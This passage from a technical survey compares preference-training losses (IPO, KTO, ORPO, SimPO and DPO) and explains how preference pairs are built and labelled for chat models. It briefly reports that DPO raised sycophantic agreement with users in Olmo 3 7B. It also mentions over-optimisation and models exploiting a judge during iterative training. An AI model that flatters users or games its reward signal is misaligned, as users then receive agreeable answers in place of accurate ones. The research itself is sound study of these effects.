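IPO needs the same pairs as DPO and has one setting, τ, in place of beta. It doesn't prevent displacement. When the target gap is 5, a pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has zero loss, and so does a pair with −4 and −9. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its value under the reference model.

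A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the rejected answer's log-probability lead under the reference model is larger than the target, the rejected answer is still more likely when the loss reaches zero. With a target of 5 nats, this would happen to the earlier pair whose rejected answer started 10 nats ahead.

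The original evidence for IPO was limited. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as a synthetic bandit experiment, a simple choice among a few options, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The result supports IPO's proposed mechanism, but it would take separate tests to show whether IPO also resists over-optimisation in a chat model.

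### KTO: ratings of single answers

DPO cannot use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, although such ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that can. They named Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If h is the log-ratio of an answer, the loss is:

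$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \big[ 1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z_0)) \big] & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U \big[ 1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - h)) \big] & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z₀ represents the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Computing it properly would require generating new answers during training, so KTO software instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The reference point discourages crude changes because, if the model raises a good answer's probability in a way that also raises the divergence, h and z₀ rise together and the loss hardly changes.

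DPO gives the most weight to the examples that the model gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives the most weight to examples whose log-ratio equals the reference point. The weight is 0.25 at that point and shrinks in both directions. With beta at 0.1, a good answer 50 nats below the reference point has a weight of 0.007. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also ignore hard examples it needs to learn from.

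KTO's extra settings, λ_D and λ_U, weight good and bad answers respectively. For a dataset with ten bad answers to every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They also recommend a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual rate for DPO at 8 billion parameters.

The main test in the KTO paper trained the supervised version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model based on Mistral, on UltraFeedback. For KTO, each pair of answers was split into one good and one bad, which the paper calls a naive assumption because both may be good. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the model solved 53.5% after training with KTO and 40.0% after training with DPO. It still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair.

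The evidence on chat quality was weaker. GPT-4 judged versions of Mistral-7B trained on another dataset, OpenAssistant. It preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's target answers 65% of the time, and the DPO model's answers 60% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points at 90% confidence, so the ranges overlap.

### ORPO: one stage and no reference model

To make preference training cheaper, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined it with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage and removed the reference model. They had noticed that when they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen answers alone, the rejected answers became more probable too. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a mild penalty against this to the supervised loss:

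$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log\frac{p(y^+)}{1-p(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{1-p(y^-)} \right), \qquad p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

p(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer of |y| tokens, so ORPO also corrects for length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 1/3. The odds ratio is 3, and the penalty is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral-7B, so the penalty would add 0.03 to the loss, while the supervised term would add 0.69. ORPO therefore mainly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, and it suits only datasets whose chosen answers are worth imitating.

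ORPO's supervised term directly counteracts displacement. In a run that Hong and colleagues monitored, the chosen answers gained about as much probability as under plain fine-tuning, while the rejected ones lost probability. ORPO also halves the number of forward passes per batch. Its models gave less varied answers to the same prompt than DPO models. For the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, the average similarity between answers was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO.

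The original comparisons of ORPO with DPO are poor evidence that ORPO produces better answers. For models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues scored answers with a reward model they had trained on the same preference dataset as the models. On UltraFeedback, ORPO's answer scored higher than DPO's 58% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 49% at 125 million. At 7 billion, their DPO version of Llama 2 produced answers that they could not evaluate, so beating it means little. Their best Mistral model scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and the published Zephyr model scored 11.0%, each with a standard error of about 1 point.

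### SimPO: ranking by the average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to DPO's implicit reward because the reference model plays no part when the trained model writes an answer. An answer can have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

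The new setting γ is a margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Beta no longer measures a pull towards a reference model and only scales the reward, so its values aren't comparable with DPO's. Take a pair in which the chosen answer is short and the rejected one long:

| | Chosen (50 tokens) | Rejected (200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −70 | −165 |
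| Log-probability, trained model | −60 | −160 |
| Log-ratio | +10 | +5 |
| DPO's implicit reward (beta = 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average log-probability per token | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| SimPO's reward (beta = 2) | −2.4 | −1.6 |

DPO scores the chosen answer 0.5 higher than the rejected one and gives the pair a weight of 0.38. SimPO scores the rejected answer 0.8 higher. With γ at 1, its loss is 1.95 and the pair's weight is 0.86, so training would push hard to reverse SimPO's ranking, even though DPO already ranks the pair correctly. Meng and colleagues found the same disagreement in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly. In those pairs, the chosen answer had the lower average log-probability per token.

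The argument for the average is looser than it appears, because a chat model that samples its answers generates one token at a time, without comparing averages over whole answers. In the example, the model is far more likely to generate the exact 50-token answer than the exact 200-token one, because the shorter answer's total log-probability is −60 and the longer one's is −160.

Experiments give SimPO's average better support. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, a Mistral-7B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Removing only γ lowered the win rate to 16.8%. When they added length normalisation to DPO in the same set-up, its win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%. But with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the chosen and rejected answers were similar in length, normalisation lowered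 DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. The benefit of normalising therefore depends on the lengths of the answers in the training pairs.

SimPO uses the same preference pairs as DPO but needs more tuning. The best γ in the main experiments ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, with β at 2.0 or 2.5, but a later run with pairs labelled by a different reward model used a γ of 3 and a β of 10. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, an example of over-optimisation. The loss also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data instead, and warned that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. However, SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than DPO.

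### SimPO's published gains

Meng and colleagues did their own supervised fine-tuning of the two base models in the table below, then trained them on the preference pairs already in UltraFeedback. The three instruction-tuned models each generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model, at first PairRM and later the stronger ArmoRM, marked the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected.

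GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer against its own on AlpacaEval 2, and against an older GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. Each cell gives the win rates, in percent, before preference training, after DPO and after SimPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

| Model and source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, UltraFeedback | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 |
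| Llama-3-8B base, UltraFeedback | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, PairRM | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 26.0 / 48.2 / 53.7 | 22.3 / 35.2 / 36.5 | 68.7 / 54.5 / 55.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, ArmoRM | 51.1 / 67.8 / 72.4 | 40.8 / 58.9 / 59.1 | 87.4 / 88.5 / 88.0 |

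SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points in every comparison. On Arena-Hard, its lead was large for the base models but only 0.2 to 1.3 points for the Llama and Gemma chat models, which is within the benchmark's margin of error of about 2 points. The choice of reward model used to label the preference data mattered more than the choice of loss. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM raised DPO's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 7.9 points, enough to overtake SimPO trained on PairRM's labels.

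Both methods made Llama worse at mathematics. After users reported this problem in the released SimPO model trained on ArmoRM's labels, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower learning rates. The mathematics scores below come from a different test procedure, which they also used for Gemma. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
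|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The released Llama model trained with SimPO had the highest chat score but lost 21 points on mathematics. Halving the learning rate kept nearly all of the mathematics score and about two-thirds of the chat gain. Gemma lost almost nothing on mathematics at any learning rate, and Meng and colleagues could not explain the difference. Adding a supervised loss to SimPO recovered some of Llama's mathematics score but cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

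Users' votes supported the Gemma result. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, the SimPO version ranked 25th in September 2024 and the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th. This is evidence that preference training made the model's answers more appealing to voters. It doesn't show that SimPO was better than DPO, because Meng and colleagues submitted only the SimPO version.

### The controlled comparison of March 2026

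Papers that introduce a loss usually differ in their models, data and code, so their results are hard to compare. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 training algorithms in one code base and did about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the main test was accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems.

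In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO 53.9%, IPO 52.4% and KTO 50.5%. SimPO averaged 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO. With 19 comparisons, some variant is likely to look better by luck, so Li lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0026. By this standard, no variant beat DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

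A non-significant difference does not mean that the losses are equal. DPO's own accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points (p = 0.013) may be real. Li also states that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the different accuracies reported for those seeds.

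A separate experiment compared five methods across model sizes. At 7 billion parameters SimPO moved from last place to first:

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, lenient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

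The first two columns of scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. The last column uses a more lenient rule to find the number, and there DPO leads SimPO by 4 points. Li concludes that formatting, rather than better reasoning, drives much of the change in ranking at 7 billion parameters.

SimPO's 2-point lead under strict matching is also uncertain. Li ran each method twice at this size, but a software fault gave every run the same data order, so the second run repeated the first. Li fixed the fault but reran the experiments only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of problems alone.

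Training at 7 billion parameters also used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters, but Li could not run full training at 7 billion to see whether the same was true there.

The SimPO settings are a more serious problem. Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults, yet lists a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. At those values, the reward gap equals γ only when the chosen answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 5 nats per token, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. With a beta of 2, as Meng and colleagues advise, the same γ requires only 0.25 nats. The poor result at 1.5 billion parameters therefore applies to one unusual setting, and the experiment doesn't show how a well-tuned SimPO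 would have done.

Finally, school mathematics is a narrow test. At 1.5 billion parameters, the spread between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, including a reinforcement-learning method that scored 58.0%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the spread was 0.5 points. It was no larger on three tests of general reasoning, and 0.7 points at 7 billion parameters. Li did not measure chat quality or use human preferences in training or evaluation.

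### Where other comparisons agree

Meng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most variants from chat benchmarks. IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in each of the five set-ups with Mistral and Llama. With ArmoRM's labels on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 48.2%, IPO 46.8%, ORPO 38.1% and KTO 34.1%. A developer who looked only at these chat scores would miss that the order was nearly reversed on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, where ORPO scored 66.7%, KTO 66.4%, IPO 56.3% and DPO 54.5%.

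Two groups found that KTO beats DPO on mathematics, using almost the same recipe: a Mistral-7B model, supervised training on the UltraChat dataset, then preference training on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured a 13.5-point lead for KTO, and Meng and colleagues measured 16.8 points. The groups disagree about ORPO, which was 3.5 points behind DPO in the first set of experiments and 20.4 points ahead in the second. DPO scored 40.0% in the first and 21.8% in the second. Differences in training settings and test procedure therefore changed DPO's score by 18.2 points, more than switching from DPO to KTO changed the score in either group's experiments.

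The evidence on removing the reference model is mixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which DPO consistently beat two reference-free variants and a strong reference model improved the results further. This agrees with Li's results for SimPO on small models, but not with Meng and colleagues' results on chat. Spangher and colleagues (2025) ran a larger benchmark, covering 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but Li notes that it used a single model size, so it cannot test whether the best loss changes with scale.

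### What speaks for each choice

DPO is a sensible default for a developer who has preference pairs and a fine-tuned chat model. It has one main setting besides the learning rate, and no successor consistently beats it on both chat and mathematics. SimPO has the best published chat results at 7 to 9 billion parameters and uses less memory than DPO, but it requires careful tuning and a check that mathematics performance hasn't dropped. KTO suits data made up of ratings of single answers, or data with few good answers. ORPO suits a developer who starts from a base model and can run only one stage of training. In most of Meng and colleagues' tests, it also preserves mathematics performance better than DPO but improves chat less. The case for IPO is mainly theoretical, and is strongest when the labels are nearly unanimous and the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers keeps growing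 under DPO.

A published lead of a few points is a weak reason to switch losses, because tuning can produce one. In Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs on Llama, changing only the learning rate moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 15 points, almost three times SimPO's lead over DPO. Their listed search ranges allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If all the settings were equally good and the benchmark's noise had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of 48 would still beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. This difference is too small to explain SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, but it is comparable to most of its leads on Arena-Hard with chat models. The highest learning rate they searched was 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what KTO's inventors recommend, which may partly explain KTO's low chat scores.

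Which method wins can also depend on the judge's scoring rule. With ArmoRM's labels, the Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO led by 5.5 points only after the correction for length, since its answers were 11% shorter. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether the model's users want shorter answers. Before changing losses, a developer can try the same number of settings for DPO and the new loss, choose between them on prompts kept out of the final test, and repeat the best run of each with several seeds.

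## Making the preference pairs and choosing what labels them

In the SimPO experiments, labelling the preference pairs with a better reward model raised DPO's chat score more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. A developer making preference pairs must decide which prompts to use, who writes the answers, who or what judges them, and which answers become the chosen and rejected ones.

Published recipes differ on all four. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 16 answers per prompt and drew the rejected one from a random place in the ranking. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes pairs in which the larger of two outside models wrote every chosen answer and the smaller wrote every rejected one, and nobody judged the pairs.

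| Recipe | Prompts | Writer of the answers | Judge | Chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, chat models | UltraFeedback | the chat model, 5 per prompt | a reward model | highest / lowest score |
| Frick and colleagues | 8,000, mostly from Chatbot Arena | the chat model, 16 per prompt | a reward model | highest score / random lower rank |
| *Olmo 3*, Think models | 200,000 from 21 datasets | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | none | larger model / smaller model |

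### Which prompts to use

About a third of the Olmo 3 prompts come from chat and instruction-following datasets. The rest cover mathematics, coding, science, safety and other tasks. The Olmo team removed prompts that overlapped with its test sets, because training on test questions would make any later gain meaningless.

Some prompts teach the model very little. If someone asks whether the model is an AI assistant, all its answers will be much the same, and a label that prefers one to another is close to noise. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a way to find such prompts before training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns each difference in score into a predicted preference. The preference variance measures how far these predictions lie from 50%:

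$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \Big( \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \Big)^2$$

Preference variance is zero when all answers score the same and can't exceed 0.25. Five answers that score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 have a preference variance of 0.13. If four answers score 4 and one scores 0, the variance is only 0.09, although the gap between best and worst is the same. The measure therefore favours prompts whose scores differ across all the answers, and a single outlier counts for less than it would in a ranking by largest gap.

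Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct separately on the highest-variance half, a random half and the lowest-variance half of each of two prompt collections. The high-variance half beat the random half on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Selecting by variance also beat selecting by largest score gap in six further comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Most of these leads are small enough to be noise individually, but selecting by variance won all ten comparisons. A reward model with 1 billion parameters selected prompts about as well as one with 8 billion.

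Another experiment used only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, along with the dataset's original labels. The paper calls these labels human, but an AI judge produced them. Llama's win rate rose from 24.8% to 34.3%, compared with 32.5% after training on the full dataset. This method needs fewer labels, but the developer still has to generate and score several answers to every prompt to find that 10%.

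The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on a prompt's gradient that shrinks as the prompt's preference variance falls, with the variance computed from the model's own implicit rewards. Read literally, the limit would be zero at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, yet DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 then.

### Who writes the answers

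On-policy pairs contain answers written by the model in training, so their labels compare things that model does, such as giving a caveat or leaving it out. In pairs written by other models, the two answers may differ in ways that never arise in the trained model's output, and much of DPO's training then goes into adjusting answers that were already improbable. However, the chosen answer in an on-policy pair can only be as good as the best one the model writes, and two answers from one model are often nearly alike, which makes displacement more likely.

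Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance of getting a correct answer is 67% with five attempts and 97% with 16. But the labelling reward model still has to pick out the correct answer, and a larger sample also contains more bad answers that it wrongly scores highly. Frick and colleagues tested this by having reward models pick from up to 32 attempts on five tests with checkable answers. When InternLM2-7B-Reward picked from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, its average accuracy peaked at 60.8% and was 58.1% with all 32. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, it fell from a peak of 56.5% to 46.2%. A reward model's reliability can therefore depend on which model wrote the answers.

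A small share of on-policy data may be enough to help. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model based on Llama 3.1, on UltraFeedback prompts with answers from other models. When they made 10% of the data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen answers in the rest of the data were worse, the same 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. They went no higher than 20% because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable, though Meng and colleagues improved three chat models with on-policy pairs alone.

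### Iterative DPO

Preference pairs that are on-policy when training begins become off-policy as it continues, because the model changes with every step while the answers in the dataset stay the same. Frick and colleagues call their own training off-policy for this reason, although the starting model wrote every answer.

Iterative DPO makes new preference pairs in each round. The current model answers a batch of prompts, the labelling reward model or another judge scores the answers, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. This brings DPO closer to classical RLHF, but requires generating and labelling answers several times. Scoring new answers allows each round to correct faults that appeared during the previous one, including answers that became more likely through displacement and weren't in any earlier pair.

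The procedure also gives the model repeated chances to exploit the same judge. How strongly it does so depends on the reference model. Some developers replace the reference with the latest model at the start of each round. In the ideal solution of the classical objective, one round multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If the reward stays the same and the reference moves up each time, k rounds give

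$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds with beta at 0.1 have the same target model as one round with beta at 0.033. A developer who compares only consecutive rounds would see three modest changes and could miss how much the final model differs from the original.

A cheaper variant keeps a fixed set of good chosen answers and takes only the rejected ones from the current model. Pan and colleagues show that this amounts to little more than supervised fine-tuning. When beta is small, every pair's weight stays near one half, so the update pushes up the chosen answers and pushes down the model's own answers with equal force. But the average of ∇log π(y) over a model's own answers is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1. The downward push cancels out on average, and what remains is roughly

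$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

which is the supervised gradient on the chosen answers, apart from a small pull towards the reference model. The experiments agree. On UltraFeedback this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and plain supervised training on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. On a smaller dataset the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Fresh rejected answers alone do not give a developer the benefits of iterative DPO.

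Fresh answers can also be used to filter the dataset. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) had the model answer each prompt at the start of every epoch. If a reward model scored the new answer above the dataset's chosen answer, they discarded the pair, reasoning that it would teach the model to write worse answers than it already could. The model never trains on the new answers, so errors in the reward model do less harm than in iterative DPO. In tests on models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the filter improved on plain DPO. Morimura and colleagues also found that poor answers in the dataset hurt DPO more than RLHF.

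### Picking the chosen and rejected answers

Pan and colleagues tested how much chosen answers matter. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu 3 8B on different combinations of these answers, with three runs for each.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
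|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7% | 46.8% | 76.8% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 62.2% | 80.4% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 58.6% | 80.8% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 58.7% | 79.0% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 61.3% | 79.5% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 58.0% | 78.6% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 56.1% | 79.3% |

Lowering the chosen answer by three ranks lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while raising the rejected answer by three ranks lowered it by 2.9. In a second experiment, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected answers was nearly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The common advice to make the gap as wide as possible therefore works mainly because it tends to select better chosen answers. These results also explain why picking the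 rejected answer at random, as in Frick and colleagues' recipe, need not hurt performance much.

"Quality" here means the score from one reward model, and AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge that may favour the same kinds of responses as that model. The effect was much smaller on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers effectively set a ceiling on what the model can learn. Their own mathematics gives a more complicated picture. If π_w is the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected ones, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

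$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

With beta at 1 and rejected answers drawn from the reference model, fully optimised DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen answers exactly. At the usual beta of 0.1, the ratio of an answer's probability among the chosen answers to its probability among the rejected ones is raised to the tenth power. Suppose 40% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones are bulleted lists. The odds of a list are then 0.67 among the chosen answers and 0.25 among the rejected, a ratio of 2.67, which becomes about 18,000 when raised to the tenth power. Real training stops far short of that limit but moves towards it, so a mild bias in the labels can become a strong tendency in the model.

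The same amplification can also help the developer. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3 32B had begun to make the Olmo team's 7-billion-parameter Think model worse. The team instead paired those answers with much weaker ones from Qwen3 0.6B, an approach known as delta learning. The theory is that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, so the chosen answer need not be better than what the model already writes. After DPO on these pairs, the model's score rose from 57.6% to 62.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, from 67.8% to 75.1% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 43.9% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2. It fell by 2 points on IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, and by 2 on MATH.

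These results are compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding. Tülu 3 8B had much better answers to learn from, whereas the Olmo team had few open models that could write suitable reasoning. A developer who has better answers should use them as the chosen ones. When none are available, a weak rejected answer is worth trying, but the choice of the two models that generate the answers matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model performed consistently poorly when other single pairs of models generated the answers.

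Preference pairs made without a judge can also teach unintended behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users at different stages of training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, made without a judge, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training only on the judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the delta-learning pairs.

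### People, AI judges and reward models

According to *Olmo 3*, the developers of Tülu 3 and its sibling OLMo 2 collected answers from a diverse pool of models and had a language model judge them. The Olmo 3 team returned to this method for half of the data described above, because judged pairs and delta-learning pairs improved the non-reasoning model in complementary ways. DPO raised that 7-billion-parameter model's score from 21.8% to 43.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 65.1% to 79.6% on MATH.

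People are the most direct source of preferences but the most expensive, and they seldom label new answers from a developer's own model. AI judges are cheaper, and reward models are cheaper still when there are many answers, because they score each answer once instead of comparing every pair.

Frick and colleagues compared AI judges and reward models on 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, on answers by 20 leading models of the time. A combination of several AI judges agreed with the voters 68.6% of the time, GPT-4o alone 67.7%, and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, 66.6%. A baseline that favours the longer answer reached 59.8%, ahead of three well-known reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

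All these figures are modest, and it isn't obvious how much a few points of accuracy matter after DPO training on the labels. To find out, Frick and colleagues trained models on the labels and tested them with users.

### Nine labelling reward models, one chat model

The experiment was part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a project to find tests that predict how well a reward model will work in training. The researchers took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and added 500 each from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to every prompt, at varying temperatures to make the answers more diverse.

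Each of nine reward models then scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen one in its dataset. The researchers took the rejected answer from a random rank, using the same rank for all nine reward models so that chance would not favour any of them. This produced nine datasets of 8,000 pairs. Training the same starting model on each, with the same DPO settings, gave nine chat models that differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

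From 10 to 16 September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared pairs of answers from these nine models and three unmodified Llama models, and learned which models had written them only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, with each model appearing in about 2,030. The last column gives each reward model's agreement with the earlier 16,038 votes.

| Labelling reward model | Arena score | 95% interval | Expected win rate against the untouched model | Accuracy on human votes |
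|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55.4% | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54.4% | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 53.7% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 51.6% | 60.6% |
| None (untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 50% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 49.7% | 62.4% |
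| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49.3% | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49.1% | 59.3% |

The win rates follow from the definition of the Arena score, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For the best model, the lead is 38 points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1216-1178)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.095}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.80} \approx 0.55$$

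The best trained model's 38-point lead over its starting point means that users would prefer it in about 55 of 100 comparisons. Training on 8,000 pairs closed about three-quarters of the gap between the starting model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters and scored 1228. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the best model's lead shrank to 32 points.

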